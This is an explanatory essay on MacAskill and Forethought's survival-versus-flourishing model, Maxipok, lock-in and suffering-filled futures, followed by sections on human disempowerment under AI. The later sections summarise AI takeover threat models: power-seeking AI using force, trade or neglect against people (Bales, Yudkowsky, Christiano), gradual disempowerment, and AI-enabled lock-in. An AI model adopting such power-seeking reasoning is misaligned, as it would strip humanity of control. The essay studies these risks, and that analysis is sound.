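S, for "Surviving", is the probability that humanity avoids a near-worthless future this century. F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity succeeds, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. He illustrates the model with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which are close to his own estimates.

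| Change | S | F | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | – |
| End the risk of a near-worthless future | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Make the future slightly better | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |
| Make the future as good as possible | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |

Raising flourishing (F) from 10% to 100% would do 36 times as much good as removing the risk altogether, and raising it to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk.

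The ratio depends heavily on the two estimates. It equals S × (1 − F) divided by F × (1 − S), so flourishing is the bigger problem whenever F is lower than S. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a ratio of 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%, and 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. Someone who expected AI to end in disaster might put S at 10% and F at 50%, which would make survival the bigger problem by a factor of nine.

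### Why "Surviving" is not survival

S is the chance that humanity "Survives" in MacAskill's sense, which excludes both extinction and worthless futures with people in them, such as rule by an AI with worthless goals. Forethought sets the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 100%, where "best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the futures we might get. On this scale, humanity fails to "Survive" if something happens this century that almost guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero.

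So protecting people from extinction would achieve less than the table suggests. Suppose *Homo sapiens* has a 95% chance of lasting the century, including a 15% chance that people live on but the future is nearly worthless. S is then 80%. If all extinction risk were eliminated and the worlds saved from extinction turned out like the others, S would rise only to about 84%, and the value of the future from 8% to 8.4%.

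The rescued worlds might also be worse than the others, because a society that barely avoids killing itself is probably making other mistakes too. In an example from Forethought, our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%, so the average F is 10%. But if we learn that only our own efforts prevented a catastrophe, we are 95% likely to be in the badly run world, and our estimate of F should drop to 1.9%. On the other side, Forethought notes that if computers turn out to be capable of far more than we think, AI is more dangerous but the best futures are also better.

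Human survival matters less still if another civilisation would take our place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation after us at over 50%, provided most other mammals survived, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. If these civilisations would be about as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. This reduction applies only from an impartial point of view, not from that of a parent who wants her grandchildren to live.

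### What a low score means

F is measured against the best feasible future, so an F of 10% does not imply misery. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and great happiness, with no war and hardly any suffering, even among animals. They think even this world could score low.

The series is much more hopeful by the everyday standard of whether people have good lives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that people with advanced technology will generally get far more of what they want for themselves than they do today. This prediction would fail if a few people kept the resulting abundance to themselves.

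Part of the gap between the two standards comes from size. If value adds up across galaxies, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value that is possible.

The rest comes from mistakes that future people might never notice. They might own digital minds as we own software, and those minds might be able to suffer. They might give such minds the vote and be outnumbered within a year, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. They might fill the universe with blissful beings that never learn or love anything, or reject bliss when it was all that mattered. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, and they don't say which of these would be the mistake.

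They also offer a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, although the average factor scores 0.5. A society that scored 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the last would also score about 0.03. Similarly, someone with money, friends and work she loves may still be wretched if she is in constant pain.

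The model probably underestimates the value of the average future in one respect, because its factors are unlikely to be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would presumably do better on other questions too. If all five scores always matched, the average future would score about 0.17. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that no factor can fall below zero, so the model rules out futures that are worse than nothing and may overestimate the average for that reason. It also notes that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best, which would make flourishing astronomically more important than survival. One could accept that conclusion, but it is also a reason to distrust the model.

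### Maxipok and the two clusters

So much work on the long-term future concentrates on avoiding catastrophe, which is odd if F matters this much. The usual justification is Bostrom's rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome" when acting for the impartial good. An OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe, and the rule does not account for how good that outcome is.

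In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi measure what it leaves out. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the person simply wastes the time or money. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The impact of the action is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first part is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Suppose the baseline is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and a future worth 10 points if it is avoided.

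| Action | P | K | Catastrophe part | Quality part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer laboratories | 82% | 10 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Better laws on digital minds | 80% | 11 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| A permanent surveillance treaty | 82% | 9.5 | +0.20 | −0.41 | −0.21 |

Under Maxipok, the treaty ranks equally with the laboratories and above the laws, even though it does more harm than good. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a similar choice, about a strong world government, as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

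Maxipok would still be a good rule if nobody could do much to change K. This would be true if likely futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one extremely good, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy*. Bostrom himself has written that existential risk is a less useful concept if futures vary continuously from bad to good.

Even if Dichotomy were true, survival would not be enough, because the lower cluster includes the catastrophes that people survive. Dichotomy would mean only that humanity could expect to flourish if it avoided *every* existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

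### Whether good societies become the best ones

Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough while others drift away. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible would go on to achieve 90%.

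They reply with the case of an immortal dictator who rules the world. He might find out what is good and not care, or make sure he never found out because he suspected it would change his mind. Being all-powerful would not in itself lead him to pursue the best future. A free society could fail in the same ways, though less completely.

Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and optimists can cite this as evidence that people already agree on a great deal. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what they are for. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

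Past moral progress gives some hope, since most countries have abolished slavery and let women vote. But the people those wrongs harmed could protest and organise. Chickens can't, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. Modern values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and that advantage could disappear once machines do all the work.

A more promising argument is that people would spend more on doing good if they were much richer. Most people care about doing good much less than they care about themselves, but there is a limit to what they can usefully spend on themselves. If they became a million times richer, they might spend most of their money on doing good. The evidence from today's rich is discouraging, though some of them may be planning to give later. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800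 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish wishes may also have no limit, because a person can always want a longer life or more galaxies than his neighbour. Even generous people could waste their wealth if they are mistaken about what is good, for example by building temples to a god who doesn't exist.

Forethought thinks convergence is unlikely whatever morality turns out to be. If there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants, they may seem so strange that people who learn them won't act on them. If what is right depends instead on what each person would want after reflection, there is little reason to expect billions of people to end up wanting the same thing. This is a strong reason to doubt that people will reach the near-perfect agreement a very narrow target requires, but a much weaker reason to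 doubt that most people will come to agree that cruelty is bad.

People may not all have to agree, because those with different values can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, each side gets almost everything it wants. Such trades fail when both sides want the same galaxies for different purposes, or when so few people hold power that none of them has the right values.

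Forethought considers trade the most likely route to a very good future. In an earlier book, MacAskill put the value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he then settled on 5% to 10%. If the chance of survival is 80%, moving from 1% to 10% shrinks the flourishing problem from about 400 times the size of the survival problem to 36 times. The exact figure deserves little weight, since one person's estimate changed this much on reflection.

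### Whether value has a low ceiling

One can also defend Dichotomy by denying that the best future is so much better than a merely wonderful one. Perhaps value rises with total well-being at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. If common-sense utopia is already close to that ceiling, humanity will either die out soon or achieve most of the value it could.

Most people's choices suggest that they believe something like this. In the essays, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for such a gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their own view isn't intuitively obvious.

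They reply that it is surprisingly hard to turn the intuition into a theory. The ceiling on value has to be low enough for most futures to come near it, yet high enough that we are not there already. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, then humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over so small a range, value rises almost in proportion to what we add, so we should act as if there were no ceiling. A universe-wide ceiling would also mean that the happiness of ancient Egyptians could affect what we ought to do today, which seems strange.

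The ceiling could apply only to the difference that humanity makes. But then it matters how we count bad things. Suppose we add up the good and the bad separately, each with its own limit, and one solar system of common-sense utopia gets us halfway to the upper limit. One solar system of suffering should then get us halfway to the lower one. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach, so a civilisation that filled all but one of them with joy, and the last with torment, would lose half of the achievable value.

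If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a little suffering no longer ruins an otherwise good future. But a universe with a million galaxies of joy and a million galaxies of torment would be worth nothing, and adding one pleasant solar system would make it mostly great.

These objections are serious, but they count against particular formulas more than against the intuition. Someone who is more confident that common-sense utopia would be a triumph than she is in any theory of value can reasonably put F much higher than 10%. On her view, survival without catastrophe might come close to securing flourishing.

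### Whether the best uses of resources dwarf the rest

A defender of Dichotomy can also make the opposite argument, that the best things are so good that nothing else counts. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. Suppose almost everything else people might plausibly make is less than a thousandth as good. Then the future is superb if society makes valorium and nearly worthless by comparison if it doesn't.

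There is little evidence on this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

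MacAskill and Assadi suggest a test in which you choose between ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience any being could have, with the rest of the ten years neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were more than about a thousand times better than anything you have known, the three days would be the better choice. Most people would probably take the ten years, or at least hesitate. But we may be unable to imagine such an experience, and there was no evolutionary pressure to make us capable of it. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

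This defence could also leave Maxipok of little use as a guide to protecting people. Common-sense utopia contains no valorium, so it would belong in the lower cluster. By Forethought's threshold of 0.1 points, a hundred billion free and happy people might then have failed to "Survive", which would put them in the same class as the victims of a pandemic.

### Divided resources and doubts about value

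MacAskill and Assadi also have two objections to Dichotomy that apply whichever defence one prefers. One is that different groups may end up with different parts of the cosmos. If a third of it goes to people who make the best use of it and the rest to people who waste it, the future is worth about a third of the maximum and so falls in neither cluster. People today might be able to nudge that fraction up or down without changing the probability of any catastrophe.

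The other is that we don't know whether Dichotomy is true. If we think futures are as likely to be spread evenly as to fall into two clusters, we should still give substantial probability to futures in the middle. A defender could answer that we should act as if Dichotomy were true because more would be at stake if it were. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. However large the stakes are on one theory, we can think of another on which they are a hundred times larger, and we can seldom be confident that it is a hundred times less likely.

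### Whether anything except extinction lasts

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still put survival first, on the grounds that only extinction is permanent. They could argue that empires and religions don't last, so the effects of anything else we do to improve the future will disappear over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument only supports ensuring that some civilisation of human origin continues, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy that rule.

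They also doubt that the effects of everything else fade over time, because of *lock-in*. *Persistent Path-Dependence* uses a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman: before a lock-in, it is uncertain how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities remain. Constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue, since a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably for a while before it comes to rest.

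Advanced AI could make a society's values or rulers permanent in several ways. A government could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it and store copies of that AI in many places, so that the government could always check later versions against the original. Rulers could stop ageing or copy themselves. If Stalin had been able to fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, his death would not have ended his rule. Parents or governments might choose the next generation's values, so there would be no need to suppress dissent. And if distant star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them forever.

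A lock-in need not be permanent from the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, and then for another forty. MacAskill and Assadi think that some lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They base this on judgement rather than calculation, but even if lock-in were much less likely, extinction would not be the only possible lasting outcome. A lock-in would also cut short the slow moral learning that convergence requires.

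*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that such events could last and could easily have gone otherwise, but sees no evidence that we can predict whether they would be good or bad. Immortal rulers, for example, might entrench their prejudices, or they might live long enough to learn from their mistakes. Forethought replies that anyone who wants to prevent an AI takeover already believes that one lasting civilisation would be worse than another, so long-run judgements of this kind can't be hopeless in general. This is only a partial answer, because some of these judgements are surely harder than others. Deciding how governments should share out the asteroids, for instance, is harder than seeing that a sadist should not rule the world.

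### Whether anyone can improve flourishing

The model estimates how much there is to gain, but not how much of that anyone could achieve. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position. Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, so that an extra pound or hour goes further, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. If flourishing is 36 times larger in scale, its overall advantage could be anywhere from 3.6 to 360 times.

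There are good reasons to expect that helping a surviving humanity flourish will be hard. People already want to stay alive, and Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies, based on the US government's figure of about $10 million per life. Hardly anyone would pay to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake. One foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but many governments would have to agree on fair rules for settling other stars. Some improvements also go against the interests of people alive today, who may not want digital workers to have rights. The work might also take years to produce results, and the important decisions could be over by then.

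Forethought's main reason for optimism is that work on AI safety looked just as hopeless in its early days. There were few places to work and little to fund until research and new organisations changed that. This shows that a field can become tractable, but it is only one favourable example, and fields that made no progress are less likely to be remembered.

Acting early could even do harm. The critic suggests that a space treaty signed today might be worse than one written later with the help of superintelligent AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions available. Working on survival also has an advantage that the two-factor model doesn't capture. Almost everyone can recognise that a pandemic is bad, whereas people who try to improve the far future may work towards opposing goals.

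### Futures worse than extinction

The model's case for survival assumes that F is above zero. MacAskill counts the risk of astronomical suffering as a failure of Flourishing, because the value of such a future would be far below zero rather than near it. So humanity could "Survive" in his sense and create something much worse than an empty universe.

Suppose that if humanity avoids a near-worthless future, it has a 90% chance of a future worth 20 points and a 10% chance of one worth −200. F is then 18 − 20, or −2. If S is 80%, the expected value of the future is −1.6, and ending the remaining risk of extinction would lower it to −2. Halving the chance of the terrible future to 5% would instead raise F to 9 and the expected value to 7.2.

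Such a future could come about through malice. Forethought suspects that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for fun. It could also result from bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torment millions of them unless he hands over his land, and she may have to carry out the threat to stay credible. Or it could result from indifference, if people spread wildlife to other planets without asking whether the animals suffer, or run digital minds for profit without asking whether they feel pain.

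In the last case, humans might have survived and flourished by the everyday standard, even though the future they built was a catastrophe for everyone else in it.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely any of this is. MacAskill and Assadi expect far fewer people to aim at the worst outcomes than at the best, which is a reason to worry less about malice, but not about threats or indifference. They also suggest that the worst suffering need not outweigh the greatest joy. Torture is much easier to produce than ecstasy, but this may be an accident of evolution. An animal can lose everything in a minute by being killed but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so pain had to be stronger than pleasure. Minds with a different history might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain.

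The possibility of a terrible future is especially awkward for people who believe that value has a low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which the whole solar system supports beings who live long lives in agony. A wonderful world ten times the size may not seem ten times better, but an infernotopia ten times the size seems about ten times worse. So there may be a limit to how good the world can be but not to how bad. If one solar system of happiness is close to the upper limit and all 10^22 star systems could fill with torment, even a one-in-10^22 chance of that would make human survival bad on balance. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to doubt the low limit, and they do not recommend extinction. Even someone who accepted the conclusion would do better to make terrible futures less likely, if she could, than to choose extinction, which would rule out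 the good futures too.

A practical choice can depend on how much weight these futures deserve. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The scores below use their illustrative values for three moral views and assume that the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

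| Moral view | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Value has no ceiling and no floor | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Value has a ceiling and a floor | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Value has a ceiling but no floor | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The cautious option gives people a 95% chance of surviving into a world they would love, and it is the better choice on two of the three views. On the view without limits, a common-sense utopia is worth so little that it is better to accept a 30% chance of extinction or dystopia for a higher chance of the best future.

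## Whether people could live on and flourish after losing power

People might run a common-sense utopia themselves, or machines might run it for them, and both worlds could have the same peace, health and friendships. Whether people would flourish under the machines depends on whether power is itself part of a good life, and on whether people without power would keep the other parts.

### Whether power is part of a good life

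Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. According to *hedonism*, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. According to *desire-satisfaction theories*, it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. According to *objective-list theories*, some things improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. The lists differ, but they often include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy.

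Hedonists can value power only for its effects. If the contented people of the opening case feel as much pleasure as self-governing people would, hedonists have to conclude that they are doing just as well. The best-known objection is the *experience machine* in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give you any experience you liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was real. Nozick thought we would have good reason to refuse, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were.

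The experience machine is a poor guide to life under machine rule, because someone in the tank loses other people, the truth and all real achievement along with power. Contented people under machine rule would still have real friends and gardens. Some of our reluctance to enter the tank may also be a dislike of change. If you learned that you had been in it all your life, you might not want to leave everyone you knew.

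Pettit's example of a slave with a kindly master isolates the effect of lacking power better. The slave does as he likes, and his friends and his work are real. He lacks only protection against the master changing his mind. According to hedonism, this makes his life worse only if he worries about it or the master does change his mind. In practice he probably would worry, and would flatter the master to keep him in a good mood. But if nobody ever told him that he was a slave, it's hard to find anything in his daily life that the master's power has made worse.

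We can still think the master wrongs him. A burglar who lets himself into your house, touches nothing and leaves has wronged you, though your life goes on as before. So people can object to domination without claiming that nobody can flourish under it.

On desire-satisfaction theories, whether people could flourish after losing power depends on which desires count. If Maria wants human beings to decide how humanity settles the stars, and AI systems take that decision away, then on the view that every desire counts, her life goes worse even if she never finds out. Many desire theorists count only desires about one's own life, because otherwise your life would go worse if a stranger you once met on a train and wished well later fell ill. Under that restriction, Maria's wish about the stars may not count, though her wish to choose her own job still does.

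Rulers could also remove a desire instead of satisfying it. Children who grew up under machine rule might not want to govern, and on the simplest desire theories, lacking power would not make them worse off. Some theorists count only the desires people would have if they were well informed and had formed them freely. On this view, the children would be missing something if experiencing self-government would make them want more of it.

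Autonomy appears on many objective lists, but it usually means running one's own life, and the contented people do that even though machines steer civilisation. Someone can also rule without autonomy. A queen might approve every law in her realm while courtiers decide whom she marries and where she lives. A defender of objective lists who wants to count steering civilisation as part of well-being needs another entry, such as a share in humanity's great achievements. This addition is plausible, because a doctor who helped to eradicate smallpox has something in her life that people who merely live without smallpox do not. Under machine rule nobody could do anything comparable, though people could still raise children, paint and play chess, which remains popular decades after computers began beating the best players.

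However, steering civilisation can hardly be *necessary* for flourishing. Most people have never had any say over where civilisation goes, as noted in the earlier objection about powerless workers. If flourishing required such a say, almost nobody would ever have flourished. Running one's own life is much more plausibly necessary. So people could in principle flourish after humanity had lost its influence over civilisation, provided that whoever held power left them free in their daily lives and supplied what they needed. Whether anyone in power would do so is a causal question.

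### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its power without any AI system trying to take it. They say large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people fed, healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues think this reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

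In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want money, which you earn by doing work that someone will pay for.

Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him. *Rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, need their citizens less. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and can more easily ignore everyone else.

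Cultures need people too, because ideas and customs have always spread from one person to another. A useful custom, such as a good way to settle quarrels, tends to spread because it helps the community that practises it, while a custom that ruins a community usually disappears with it. This limits the harm customs can do, though many harmful ones have lasted for centuries.

Being needed gives people only limited protection. Plantation owners needed their slaves, so they fed them, but they also worked them brutally. Needing someone's labour is a reason to keep them alive and able to work, but not much of a reason to let them flourish. Workers won many improvements, such as shorter hours, by threatening to strike, and that threat would no longer work in a fully automated economy.

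### What happens when nobody needs people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI systems that could do nearly everything people do would leave them few other tasks to move to. A firm that insisted on human staff would pay more and decide more slowly than its rivals, so firms would hand AI the work first, and then decisions about investment and suppliers. Young people would have little reason to spend years training for jobs they expected machines to take, and the resulting shortage of skilled people would make firms depend on machines even more. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so a long period of rising pay would not prove that workers were safe.

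Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but make a shrinking share of the economy's decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs in a very rich economy, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody finds it worthwhile to maintain the supply chains that bring them food. Some pleasures might stay cheap, such as virtual worlds and mood-lifting drugs. Hedonists might have to count a hungry person who spends all day in a blissful virtual world as doing rather well.

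A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would lose little by neglecting its citizens. Machines built to obey would follow an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do. With good enough surveillance, the government could stop a protest before it started. Citizens might keep the vote while the politicians they elected passed whatever laws machines drafted.

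Culture would change because AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves. An ideology that harmed its followers would no longer have to die out with them, and new ones might appear faster than people could learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat often took on a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

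They compare the milder cultural outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and reach more people than their ancestors did, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries that surround them. People could similarly produce more and better art than ever while having little effect on the culture as a whole.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the state to correct the economy, or voters to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose most people lose their jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a generous income. Nobody is poor, but people now depend on the government for everything, and it needs very little from them. If the government also decides what AI systems may tell people, to protect them from manipulation, it has a say over what they hear about the government. Giving voters more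 control over the state would help only if AI-made propaganda had not already changed what they wanted.

Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, to clear the way for more automation. A country that refused to automate could fall behind others, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough, because every owner could get what they asked for while humanity as a whole lost control.

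The argument leaves open how long institutions can go on serving people they no longer need. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive for decades after a government finds another source of income. It isn't a full test, because the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians as workers and soldiers. States also look after people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old, and partly because people care about one another. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that competition would wear this concern down, but they don't estimate how fast. It could take ten years or several centuries.

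### Losing power through collapse

In that account, institutions keep functioning but no longer serve people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how they might instead stop functioning altogether. Many smaller harms could weaken society until a single shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She calls this *accumulative* risk. Most discussions of AI risk instead concern what she calls *decisive* risk, such as a superintelligent AI that suddenly turns everything into paperclips.

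In her example, set in 2035, nobody can tell real videos from fake ones. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automated trading makes markets unstable, so people stop trusting the media and public institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. False stories about who is to blame make it hard to organise repairs, regional conflicts grow into wars, and people lose their comfort and their power at the same time.

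Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or permanently ruining its future. She replies that today's world is far more connected, so trouble in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. Societies recovered from the pandemic, and the survivors of a worldwide blackout would still have books, tools and strong reasons to rebuild. She sees no reason to think accumulative risk is less likely than decisive risk, but she gives no probability for either. She calls for computer simulations of how such harms interact.

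### When AI systems would gain from force, trade or neglect

The outlook is different if some AI systems do seek power. Bales assumes that they would, and that they wouldn't care about human welfare. Such systems would then treat people according to what they could gain from them.

An AI would gain from using force against people only if they were useful or dangerous to it. A weak AI couldn't overpower us, and a vastly stronger one would gain little by ordering us about, because it could do all its own work and we would pose no threat to it. Bales calls the range of abilities between these two the "Goldilocks zone". AI systems will probably pass through this zone if their abilities grow gradually, but may skip it if their abilities grow in a sudden leap. A system that did pass through might oppress people for a few years and then no longer have much reason to.

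Even in the Goldilocks zone, an AI could do better by trading with people than by using force. People would resist an attack with the help of any AI systems they still controlled, and they might find allies among the attacker's rivals. An AI that paid for human work would avoid these risks. But wages would protect people only while their work earned enough to live on. If a machine could do a day's human work for a penny's worth of electricity, nobody would pay a person much more than a penny for it.

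An AI with no use for people might also take the resources that people need, depending on its goals. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, can always use more land and energy. Systems that each need little could do similar damage if there were enough of them. So becoming useless to AI systems would free people from forced labour but also remove one reason not to harm them.

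Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have unlimited goals, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Aristocrats and horses

Optimists reply that a group can lose power and still be better off. Landowning families dominated British politics in 1800, and the industrial revolution gradually shifted wealth and influence to manufacturers. The descendants of a duke from that time now have anaesthetics, antibiotics and central heating, and can expect to live longer than he did. They gained from economic growth that their class no longer controlled, and perhaps humanity could too.

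Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge that draws a different lesson from the same history. Millidge argues that the aristocrats started with most of the land and still lost power, so owning capital today would not keep humanity in charge during a period of rapid growth. This is compatible with the optimists' point, which is about living standards rather than power.

The comparison is weaker than it looks even as a point about living standards. Aristocrats could take up professions or marry into business families. The manufacturers who overtook them were human and needed the same air and water, and the same laws protected dukes' fields and manufacturers' factories. Britain is also a favourable example, since revolutionaries guillotined many French aristocrats in the 1790s, and Russian aristocrats lost their estates, and often their lives, after 1917.

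Horses are a less comforting comparison. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. This happened without any attack on them, because farmers stopped breeding and feeding animals that tractors and cars had replaced. Many horses today are companions and probably live better than the ones that pulled ploughs, so the survivors may be flourishing although there are far fewer of them. But horses owned nothing and could not go to court, whereas the optimists' case depends on people keeping their property.

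### A small share of a much larger economy

People's share of wealth can fall while the amount they own rises. Suppose output grows from 100 units to 100,000 while the human share falls from 100% to 1%. People then receive 1,000 units, ten times as much as before.

The result depends on the share falling more slowly than output grows. If the share fell to 0.05%, people would receive 50 units, half of what they have today. The share could keep falling for a long time if AI systems invested better than people did. The calculation also treats people as a group. If a tenth of them owned everything humans still owned, the rest would receive only what others gave them.

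Whether ten times the income buys a better life also depends on prices. Suppose people now spend 30 of their 100 units of income on things that use a lot of land and energy, such as food and housing, and 70 on everything else. The table shows what the same way of life would cost if only the land- and energy-intensive things rose in price.

| Rise in the price of land and energy | Cost of today's way of life | Left over from 1,000 units |
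|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 |
| 10 times | 370 | 630 |
| 31 times | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 times | 3,070 | −2,070 |

If the price rose more than 31-fold, people could no longer afford to live as they do today, even with ten times the income. Such a rise is quite possible for land because nobody can make much more of it. If buyers kept spending the same fraction of their income on land, a thousandfold rise in output would make it about a thousand times as expensive. People with 1% of all income could then rent or buy about 1% of the land. Energy may be less of a problem because machines could build more solar panels, including in space.

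People who owned enough land wouldn't need to buy any, and rising land prices would make them rich. Their safety would then depend on whether the law still recognised their ownership. An optimist can point out that each of us is already helpless against the rest of society, and that the law protects us anyway. AI systems might want stable property rights for their own dealings, and might hesitate to set a precedent by robbing humans. But a group can respect property among its own members and ignore everyone else's. European settlers in North America enforced land titles against one another while they took land from the people who already lived there. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who consider whether people might become too weak to defend their property rights while necessities became too expensive for them.

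### Whether AI rulers would let people live

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, in a line that Bales quotes, that an AI need not hate you, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". He and Nate Soares develop this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligent AI to end up with strange goals that nobody chose, and they think keeping people alive and free would almost never be the best way to achieve such goals. They argue that it would not need our work, and that if it wanted company, it could make companions that suited it better. It could kill everyone as a side effect of building factories and power stations until the Earth was too hot to live on.

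Paul Christiano also takes AI takeover seriously, but he is much less sure that it would kill everyone. In 2023 he put the probability of a takeover at 22% and the probability that most people would die because of one at 11%. On these figures, a takeover is about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them. One of his reasons is that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving people their share. An AI with many different concerns might care about people enough to do that. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar argument, though he thinks many people could die in the struggle for control or in the industrial expansion that followed.

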